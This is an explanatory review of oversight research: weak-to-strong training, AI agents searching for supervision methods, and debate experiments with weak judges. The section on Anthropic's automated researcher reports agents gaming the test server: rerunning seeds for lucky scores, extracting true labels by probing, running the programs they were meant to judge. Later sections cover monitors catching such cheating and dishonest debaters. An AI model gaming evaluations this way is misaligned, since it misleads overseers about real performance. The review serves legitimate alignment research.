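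This amounts to training on a blend of two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. If α is 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, which is a fairly confident "yes" even though the supervisor's label was "no". At the start of training, when α is close to 0, the target would be near 0.3, so the student learns what the task is from the supervisor before it relies on its own answers.

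With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it made no difference or hurt performance. The loss also depends on some knowledge of the right answers, since the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which made sense because they had balanced the datasets. They note that this is practical only when there are a few possible answers.

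### Whether the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, so any positive PGR means the student avoided some of its supervisor's errors. But students still copied many errors. In all three settings, students trained by plain fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. The confidence loss reduced this agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

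Longer training made the copying worse. With a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the final PGR, but finding that point requires the true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Its bounds on the student's error imply that weak supervision works better when the supervisor is accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and when the student does not train for too long.

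Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues think pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models. They warn that human errors could be easier to imitate, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

Another test suggests that student models sometimes learn more than their answers show. The researchers used true labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, the probe scored 72% on the original large model and 78% on the same model after it had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels, despite their errors, had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's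 internal activity. This does not solve the problem of getting the model to give better answers without true labels.

### EleutherAI's follow-up

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. It used the same language datasets and a few more. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was almost perfect. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models.

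Attempts to strengthen weak supervision mostly failed. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. In others, simple classifiers used the student's internal activity to replace or discard suspicious labels. Several others changed the loss. Some helped on particular datasets, but none convincingly improved results across all of them.

The confidence loss came closest to a clear improvement over plain fine-tuning, scoring better on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, a result at least this good would occur by chance only about once in 75 times. But tests that accounted for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that when the confidence loss did worse, the margin tended to be larger than when it did better. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues had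 also seen little benefit at about these model sizes, so the result does not contradict theirs.

EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, a PGR below 1 would partly reflect what the ceiling model learned from the true labels, which better elicitation could not recover. A later study found much more room for improvement, though it used different models and tasks.

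### AI agents and a PGR of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

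Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of about 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a slightly different suggested direction, and they shared results through a forum. They proposed methods, trained models and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. In a separate run without the suggested directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they reached almost three times the human score.

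The researchers next applied two of the methods to tasks that had not been used in the search, changing only the settings and not the methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much worse for code.

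These transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit to the test server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, the data developers use to choose between methods. Some agents exploited this by training the same method with many random seeds and keeping the model that happened to score best. Others found the true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

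The agents found other ways around the task on mathematics and code. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so one agent bypassed the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Agents also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct code. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and similar ones also passed their tests on mathematics and coding questions from a different distribution. They disqualified the entries they caught. They had reserved mathematics and code for checking transfer because they knew that agents could solve those tasks without weak supervision.

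The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had reached 0.78 on the original task.

This method asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on similar examples, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives B a probability of 0.8. The combined probability of A is about 0.27, so the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B just 0.52, the combined probability of A is about 0.58 and the label stays the same. Wen and colleagues found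 that the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, which helps explain the failure. They suspect "an elicitation failure on our part", since they had asked the model to answer A or B immediately, without reasoning first.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and one attempt with one method is not much evidence that the agents' discoveries fail at scale. Both this method and the confidence loss use the strong model's own predictions to correct the supervisor's labels, so they help only if those predictions are closer to the truth than the labels are. EleutherAI noted that a student repeatedly trained on its own labels might drift towards whatever idea came most naturally to it, even if that was not the intended task. In ordinary classification the most natural idea is usually the intended one, but an overseer who doubts the model's honesty cannot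 assume this.

### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), seems to demonstrate weak-to-strong supervision directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. These included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods.

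In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The scores came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the response. The researchers rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more likely to recognize that it was being tested.

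Sonnet 5 acted more like a researcher than a supervisor. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student learned from the weak model's flawed labels, and the weak model received no correction. Sonnet 5, by contrast, could try a dataset, see the audit score and try again. The result therefore depends on how well the audits detect misbehaviour, and provides little evidence about what happens when nobody can measure it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the failures they studied, which existing tests can measure, from hard-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight.

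The 65% is also not a PGR, because its floor is the strong model before repair and its ceiling is a perfect audit score. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment. Anthropic adds that the team did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

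The study is encouraging on the narrower question of whether a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment work on its successor when a good measurement exists. Cheating was also less of a problem than the April study might suggest. In the main experiments, where Opus 4.8 agents repaired much smaller models, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method hoping for a lucky score.

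### What the ratio leaves out

A student with a higher PGR can be less accurate than one with a lower PGR. In a vision experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The second student was more accurate despite its lower PGR because its ceiling was much further above AlexNet's accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier would prefer the second student, but someone studying elicitation would be more concerned that it fell further short of its ceiling.

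PGR can also make a method look better than it is, because it measures the student's improvement over its weak supervisor and ignores what the strong model could do before fine-tuning. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. A student can therefore have a positive PGR even though weak supervision made it worse. Comparing the student with the strong model before fine-tuning would reveal this and takes little compute.

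The PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. On the four datasets that EleutherAI set aside, all the models scored above 0.999 out of 1, so the whole gap was less than 0.001. A change too small to matter in practice could have moved the PGR from 0 to 1 or far below 0. Even after removing those datasets, EleutherAI had to cut some extremely low values from one of its graphs. Such values distort averages more than medians, which is a reason to report the median, as Burns and colleagues did, along with the accuracies themselves. Wen and colleagues avoided some of the problem by choosing two models with a substantial gap. The floors also differ between studies, so these results can't safely be ranked against the 0.45 that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training.

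An average can also hide a lack of progress on the hardest questions, which are the ones people are most likely to need help with. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on the test set overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Which errors remain

How much of a supervisor's error a student inherits depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. For example, one supervisor might mislabel 20% of answers at random, while another mislabels only 12% by approving every answer written in a confident tone. The student can easily learn the rule about tone, but the random mistakes have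 no pattern to learn. The less accurate supervisor could therefore produce the better student, so accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between them.

Gaps in the teacher's knowledge are harder for a student to overcome than noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses the problem in linear regression, a simple setting that allows exact results. The student can suppress much of the teacher's noise, but features that the teacher lacks limit how well the student can do, because matching the teacher forces it to discard information it could have learned. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a more hopeful case, in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and uses its own broader pretraining to learn hard ones that the teacher cannot capture.

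Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether unlimited data would remove the remaining error. They assume that a strong model contains several ways of answering, and that alignment only changes how often it uses each. For example, it might be able to answer like a careful doctor or like a salesman, and the task is to make it always answer like the doctor. The supervisor provides imperfect examples of the doctor's answers. One approach trains the strong model directly on these examples. Another, label refinement, shows them to the strong model and asks it to write better ones.

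Both approaches leave an error that more data does not remove. If the model mistakes the examples for the salesman's one time in ten, a tenth of the refined answers will come from the salesman, however many questions it answers. Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that avoids the error by working backwards from the distorted labels to the true mixture, but they describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their result shows a limit of two common approaches under specific assumptions, and leaves open whether another method could do better.

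Weak supervision can also fail outright when the data differ from what the supervisor was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with image classifiers. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, giving a negative PGR. This is a serious weakness for scalable oversight, since people supervising superhuman AI would often be judging work unlike any they had seen before.

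A strong model trained with weak supervision can be confidently wrong where the weak model is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They compared four training procedures on two datasets of human preferences about harmless answers, using models from the Llama family. They counted a case if the strong model's score for the correct answer was below 0.25 and the weak model's score was between 0.25 and 0.75. Such cases ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% of the strong model's errors.

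A procedure that used reinforcement learning for both models produced the highest figure, but a different procedure did worst on the other dataset. Osooli and colleagues call their findings exploratory because they cover only eight combinations. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", although the measure records confident mistakes and does not test whether the model meant to mislead.

For an overseer, such mistakes may be easier to manage than inherited ones, because the supervisor's uncertainty is visible and developers could send those cases to someone better informed. If supervisor and student are both confidently wrong, neither shows that a case needs checking. Several proposed remedies depend on recognizing bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn when the weak teacher deserves trust, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025)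 retrains the student on examples it is confident about. But confidence is an imperfect guide. When Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their supervisors were surest of, it helped if the labels were very poor, but the benefit vanished once about 70% to 80% of them were correct.

### When a modest PGR is bad news

A low PGR is clear evidence against the method that produced it. The reward modelling result is the most important example, because plain training on human preferences is close to what developers already do. Burns and colleagues' experiment suggests that if the people giving the preferences understand much less than the model, most of the model's extra ability to judge answers would go unused.

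Low scores with simple methods are only weak evidence against weak-to-strong training in general. One change to the loss raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the agents' methods raised it from 0.23 to 0.97 on a preference task similar to reward modelling. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, but the 0.94 on mathematics is hard to dismiss. EleutherAI's failures and the flat result on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence, because they show that improvements often do not carry over to new models and data. Repeated failures at production scale, after a serious search for better methods there, would be a good reason for pessimism about the whole approach.

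Even a high performance gap recovered (PGR) would not show that weak supervision can help align very capable AI. EleutherAI points out that if a model happens to generalize as intended, someone still has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

How useful a given PGR is also depends on what the student is used for. Suppose a weak supervisor misses 20 of every 100 dangerous programs and a model trained on true labels misses 2. A student with a PGR of 0.5 misses 11, and one with a PGR of 0.9 misses about 4. If the 11 misses are scattered at random, a model that repeatedly submits dangerous code will probably be caught within a few attempts, but if the 4 misses all involve the same programming trick, a model that discovers the trick can use it every time.

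## Whether debate helps a judge who can already see the evidence

Weak-to-strong training uses the supervisor's judgment as it is, while debate is meant to improve it first. The simplest test of debate is to show judges debates and count how often they pick the right answer. Nearly all the early experiments ran only this test and did not train the debaters.

Debate has helped most reliably when it gave the judge information from a text they couldn't otherwise see. But supervisors of very capable AI may well be able to see every file and still be unable to tell whether the work is sound.

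### The early nulls and the hidden stories

Alicia Parrish and colleagues in Bowman's group published the first two experiments on text in 2022, and neither showed that debate helped judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test built on long passages. Judges could look at the passage but had too little time to read it properly.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the passage away, so that judges had to rely on what the debaters wrote and quoted. This is the study of human debates whose readers disagreed over whether its result was negative. A judge began near 50% confidence, could question both sides, and decided when to stop. To discourage judges from dragging a debate out until the whole story had emerged, the researchers scored them by

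S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1.

With human experts, judges were 84% accurate in 154 debate sessions and 74% accurate in 96 consultancy sessions. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, which is no detectable difference. Judges were also scored in a way that penalized extra rounds and confident mistakes. Human debate averaged −0.89, and the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those three conditions were right fairly often, but would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start.

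Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and the verified quotations but used models as debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates totalled 900 words over three rounds. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. Human judges reached 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. A model judge with the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between model judges with no access to the story and those with full access.

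Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending true answers than false ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Debate's proponents had hoped for this pattern, which the study found on one kind of question.

Stories are also practical to debate because either side can usually find a quotation that seems to help. On factual and technical questions, the side defending the wrong answer has much less material to use. New York University's group abandoned a series of debates about computer code. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites David Rein's 2024 account for the observation that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for an incorrect position.

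### Did the debaters argue or just fetch the passage?

A judge who cannot see a story benefits from any quotation that settles the question, even if the argument around it is poor. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this in Khan's own supplementary tests. Judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments, and extra rounds of debate did not raise accuracy. If rebuttal made judges more accurate, more of it should have helped. Kenton and colleagues add that a tool for certifying quotations may not exist in the situations where scalable oversight is needed.

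The human debates complicate this explanation. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more text per round than their debaters did, and revealed 5.8% of the story over a whole session, compared with 3.5% in a debate, yet judges still did worse with consultants. What a dishonest consultant withholds matters more than how much the consultant quotes. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never extracted the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence.

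So the opponent contributed more than a search tool would, because it had a motive to look for the passage that the other side would rather leave out. This helps an overseer who must rely on AI to search a million lines of code, but it doesn't test whether the overseer can follow a hard argument once the relevant lines are on the screen. Later work has often kept the restriction on what the judge can see. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) applies debate to questions about images with a judge who cannot see the image, and proposes partial access as a next step.

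### The handicapped consultant

The second difficulty is Sudhir and colleagues' objection that assigned consultancy is too easy to beat. Michael and colleagues deliberately assigned the consultant's answers to model a worst case of RLHF, in which the human cannot tell true output from false. The consultant is therefore as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one, which gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate. How much this handicaps consultancy depends on how readily the judge believes experts.

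Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and with probability b when it is wrong. If the consultant is right a fraction q of the time, the judge's accuracy is

q·a + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Suppose a rather credulous judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right (a = 0.9) and 60% of the time when it is wrong (b = 0.6). These values are invented. If the consultant is assigned its answers, it argues for the right one half the time (q = 0.5), and the judge's accuracy is 65%. When Kenton and colleagues' consultant was free to choose, it was right on 84% of the questions that came without an article. With q = 0.84, the same judge's accuracy is 82%. A debate protocol that brought this judge to 75% would be ten points better than consultancy with assigned answers and seven points worse than consultancy with chosen answers.

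The higher figure does not prove better oversight, because the judge still misses 60% of the consultant's mistakes. But it does show how much of a reported advantage can come from the choice of baseline. Consultancy fares worse in the comparison when consultants are stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that judges agree more with a stronger consultant, which lowers their accuracy under forced assignment.

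In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing COVID-19 claims were 70.1% accurate after a debate and 60.0% accurate after a consultancy. Relative to each group's starting accuracy, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points and consultancy lowered it by 1.4.

Consultancy is still worth studying in its own right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and that most people who use AI do this daily. But to test whether a second model helps, it is fairer to compare debate with the judge working alone and with a consultant who believes the answer.

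### Nine tasks without a clear gain

Kenton and colleagues made both comparisons in 2024. They turned nine datasets into two-choice questions and sampled 128 from each. Three datasets came with articles that only the debaters could read. Five had no articles and covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last had college questions with images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

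Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. On tasks with an article, it also beat the judge's unaided guess, except when Gemma was the judge. But every judge, including the weakest, did best when given the article directly, which fits the suspicion that debate was an indirect way of giving the judge the text.

On the five tasks without an article, debate's advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. Gemma did better answering directly, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn anything from a debate and Pro 1.5 had no stronger debater to learn from. If so, the informative cases are GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. One marginal success in four comparisons is weak evidence that debate helps.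 The difference was also not significant on the image questions.

Kenton and colleagues changed the set-up to see if debate would help more. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no difference, and neither did selecting the most persuasive of four arguments. They call the second result a mildly negative sign for debate training, since this selection is a simple substitute for it. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make results worse, perhaps because a weak judge then ignored reasoning better than its own. They also suspect that ordinary fine-tuning has prepared models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so a model trained to judge them might do better. Carro and colleagues found a clearer gain from debate when the judges were human and no text was hidden from them.

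When the experts could choose which answer to defend, debate's advantage was in catching errors. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, where one debater picks its preferred answer and the other must oppose it, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones. Which protocol is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the strong model errs. On the article tasks, where it chose correctly 88% of the time, open consultancy was more accurate. For training, a protocol that catches errors may be preferable even at equal accuracy, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

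The transcripts suggest some reasons for the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their best judge got wrong, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use that point. In 6 of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to reinterpret it.

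### Five pairings and a condition

Two years later, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal designed an experiment to address that weak point. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, and must decide whether the solution is correct. The proposer and the critic each argue for what they believe, over two rounds. The baseline is open consultancy with the same solution, so any difference comes from what else the judge reads.

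The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, which hidden tests can grade, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must exactly match a grid. In all five pairings, the debaters solved more problems than the judge. The gap was modest in code, where the Qwen3.5-122B debaters solved 74% and their Qwen3.5-35B judge solved 65%. It was much wider on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

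The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. For each class of verdict, F1 combines precision P, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall R, the share of such cases that the judge finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 on incorrect solutions is zero.

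On code, debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen pair. On puzzles, the gain was 14.0 points with the Gemini pair and 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging. The puzzle estimates are imprecise, with intervals running from about 6 points to more than 22, but they exclude zero. The other two pairings, both on code, showed no clear gain: +1.4 points (p = 0.23) with gpt-oss-120B and its 20B judge, and −0.2 (p = 0.93) with Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B. The experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points in those two cases, but not one of 14.

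Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. They did so at a rate 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, and they rejected correct solutions about as often. A critic could point to an input on which the program failed, or a grid that the proposed rule did not explain. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it was too suspicious when it saw only the solution, and the critic's opening raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points.

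The paper explains the split with a two-part test, which it proposes using before any debate. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic writes.

In every pairing, the debater model was better at verifying solutions than at producing them, scoring 60–74% when solving and 76–91% when verifying. That gap therefore can't explain why debate failed in two of the pairings. In those two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge to pass on. It was slightly worse than the lone judge in the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points better in the small Qwen pairing.

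For the second part, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 91–100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies, 31% of full debates, and 16% of cases where it saw only the critic's opening. The small Qwen judge did so in 67%, 53% and 25%, respectively. Each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts and is uncertain by ten points or more, which is too little to explain a drop as large as gpt-oss's.

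### What the critic's advantage is worth

The fourteen-point gain from debate on code depended on the judge's prompt and size. In further runs, the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, an estimate the paper treats as more robust, and to 3.3 points with a judge as large as the debaters. In both cases debate scored about the same as before, between 0.83 and 0.85, while consultancy's score rose. Giving the judge a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come merely from more computation or more text.

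These runs support the first condition better than the split between the five pairings does, because the researchers changed the judge but kept the debaters' solutions and arguments the same. Given only a solution, the smaller judge scored 0.66 and the larger one 0.80. Adding a critic's opening raised the smaller judge's score by 18.5 points and the larger judge's by 4.6. Debate seems to raise a cooperative judge to about the critic's level and no further, since the judge ended within three points of the critic's own macro-F1 in all three successful pairings. If so, the gain can be estimated in advance by subtracting the judge's unaided score from the critic's.

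Rebuttals did not help the judge. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as a judge who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Khan's and Kenton's tests had already suggested this. Michael and colleagues' human debates give some reason for caution, since a quarter of the mistaken judgments came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Still, no one has found a benefit from later rounds with today's models and a problem the judge can see. Irving and colleagues' theory, however, relies on the exchange of challenge and reply to let a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability.

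In a discussion of the work, Julian Michael objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", a grading procedure with an extra step. That description seems fair. The result supports having a second model check the first and showing the judge both outputs, but it gives weaker support to debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, where each side wins only if the other loses.

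Michael also worried that macro-F1 favours whichever format makes the judge say yes and no more evenly. In reply, Elasky calculated what random judges with the same approval rates would have scored on the code problems. Their scores differed by about one point, compared with the fourteen observed. The gains from debate are smaller when measured by plain accuracy, at 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen pair, and 10.8 and 10.9 on the puzzles. Those are the better numbers to compare with the ten points in Michael's own study.

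### A threshold for the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later gave a somewhat different account of their findings in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post rewritten that June. They say debate helps once the judge is capable enough to engage with a critic's reasoning, a threshold that depends on the subject. They still count the critic's advantage as a condition, but put the judge's ability first. They attribute the failures to judges who summarise arguments instead of checking them, or who make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check.

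They also added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics, with about 740 problems each. By their count, debate then did better than consultancy in five of eight cases. The macro-F1 scores from the post allow a stricter comparison, with a judge who sees the solution but no discussion of it.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
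| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

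In mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than with the bare solution, because the proposer's explanations persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success because debate beat consultancy by more than six points, but debate only brought the judge back to where it would have been without any discussion. The small Qwen judge remained below that level even with debate. Compared with the solution alone, debate gave a sizeable gain in three cases and a smaller one, about five points, in a fourth. All four come from the three model pairs that succeeded in the original paper. Kenton and colleagues' results needed the same correction for the baseline. When debate is compared with a judge whom nobody has tried to persuade, some of its successes only undo the harm of one-sided advocacy.

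The mathematics results also count against a threshold that depends only on the judge. By the post's measure, the gpt-oss judge fails on code but succeeds on mathematics, and Gemini 3 Flash gained fourteen points on puzzles even though it could solve only one in eight of them. A threshold that varies by subject could fit both results, but it is little use for prediction unless someone can say in advance where it lies for each subject.

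Another finding in the post is harder to reconcile with the paper's account. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that much of debate's present benefit probably comes from the critic being more discerning, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". Yet this judge worked through the problem itself in 98% of the debates reviewed. It apparently went through the steps of checking but still tended to reach the critic's conclusion. The two judges that did not benefit from debate followed the critic somewhat less closely on this measure.

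Some of that drop would occur even with an independent judge, since the problems that fool a critic are usually harder. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, and a commenter on the post pointed out that they may share blind spots. Testing judges and critics from different families would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, the second condition is in some doubt. If the judge is mostly following the critic, the outcome depends on the critic being better and honest, and the original worry about trusting the stronger model applies to the critic instead of the proposer.

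### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a non-adversarial alternative they call disagreement resolution. They took multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests and kept 620 on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave a verdict.

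Judges were right 19.6% of the time unaided, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. In the debates, judges could see from the transcript which two answers the experts favoured, and one of those was always right. Choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, so on average the arguments did not help the judge. On one of the three tests they pushed accuracy below chance, with GPT-4o-mini picking the right side only about a third of the time.

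The collaborative method's 62.1% beat the 57.0% from showing the judge two independent explanations with no interaction. But accepting the answer of whichever expert was stronger on that test would have given 64.6%, more than any of the protocols. The judge also hardly took part. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% is therefore close to the rate at which the two experts agreed on the correct answer. When they agree on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, nothing in the protocol alerts the judge.

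They acknowledge that they assume honest experts, and say that debate would be just as vulnerable without that assumption. The second claim is doubtful, because debate rewards an opponent for exposing a falsehood, while two models with a shared reason to mislead could use a search for consensus to support the same falsehood. Their results do suggest a role for debate with better judges. With the two stronger judges they tried, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three points, which fits the idea that a judge needs some minimum of skill before a dispute is informative.

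### How much of the record the condition predicts

This condition explains many of the earlier results. A debater who has read the story almost certainly knows more about it than a judge who has not, so hidden-text debates should help, and judges do better with them than unaided. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Gemma judged more capable debaters but could not learn from them, and in Kenton's logic transcripts a stronger judge missed flaws that the honest side had pointed out. In Jiang's experiment, the experts knew far more than the judges, but the judges could not tell which of the two experts to follow.

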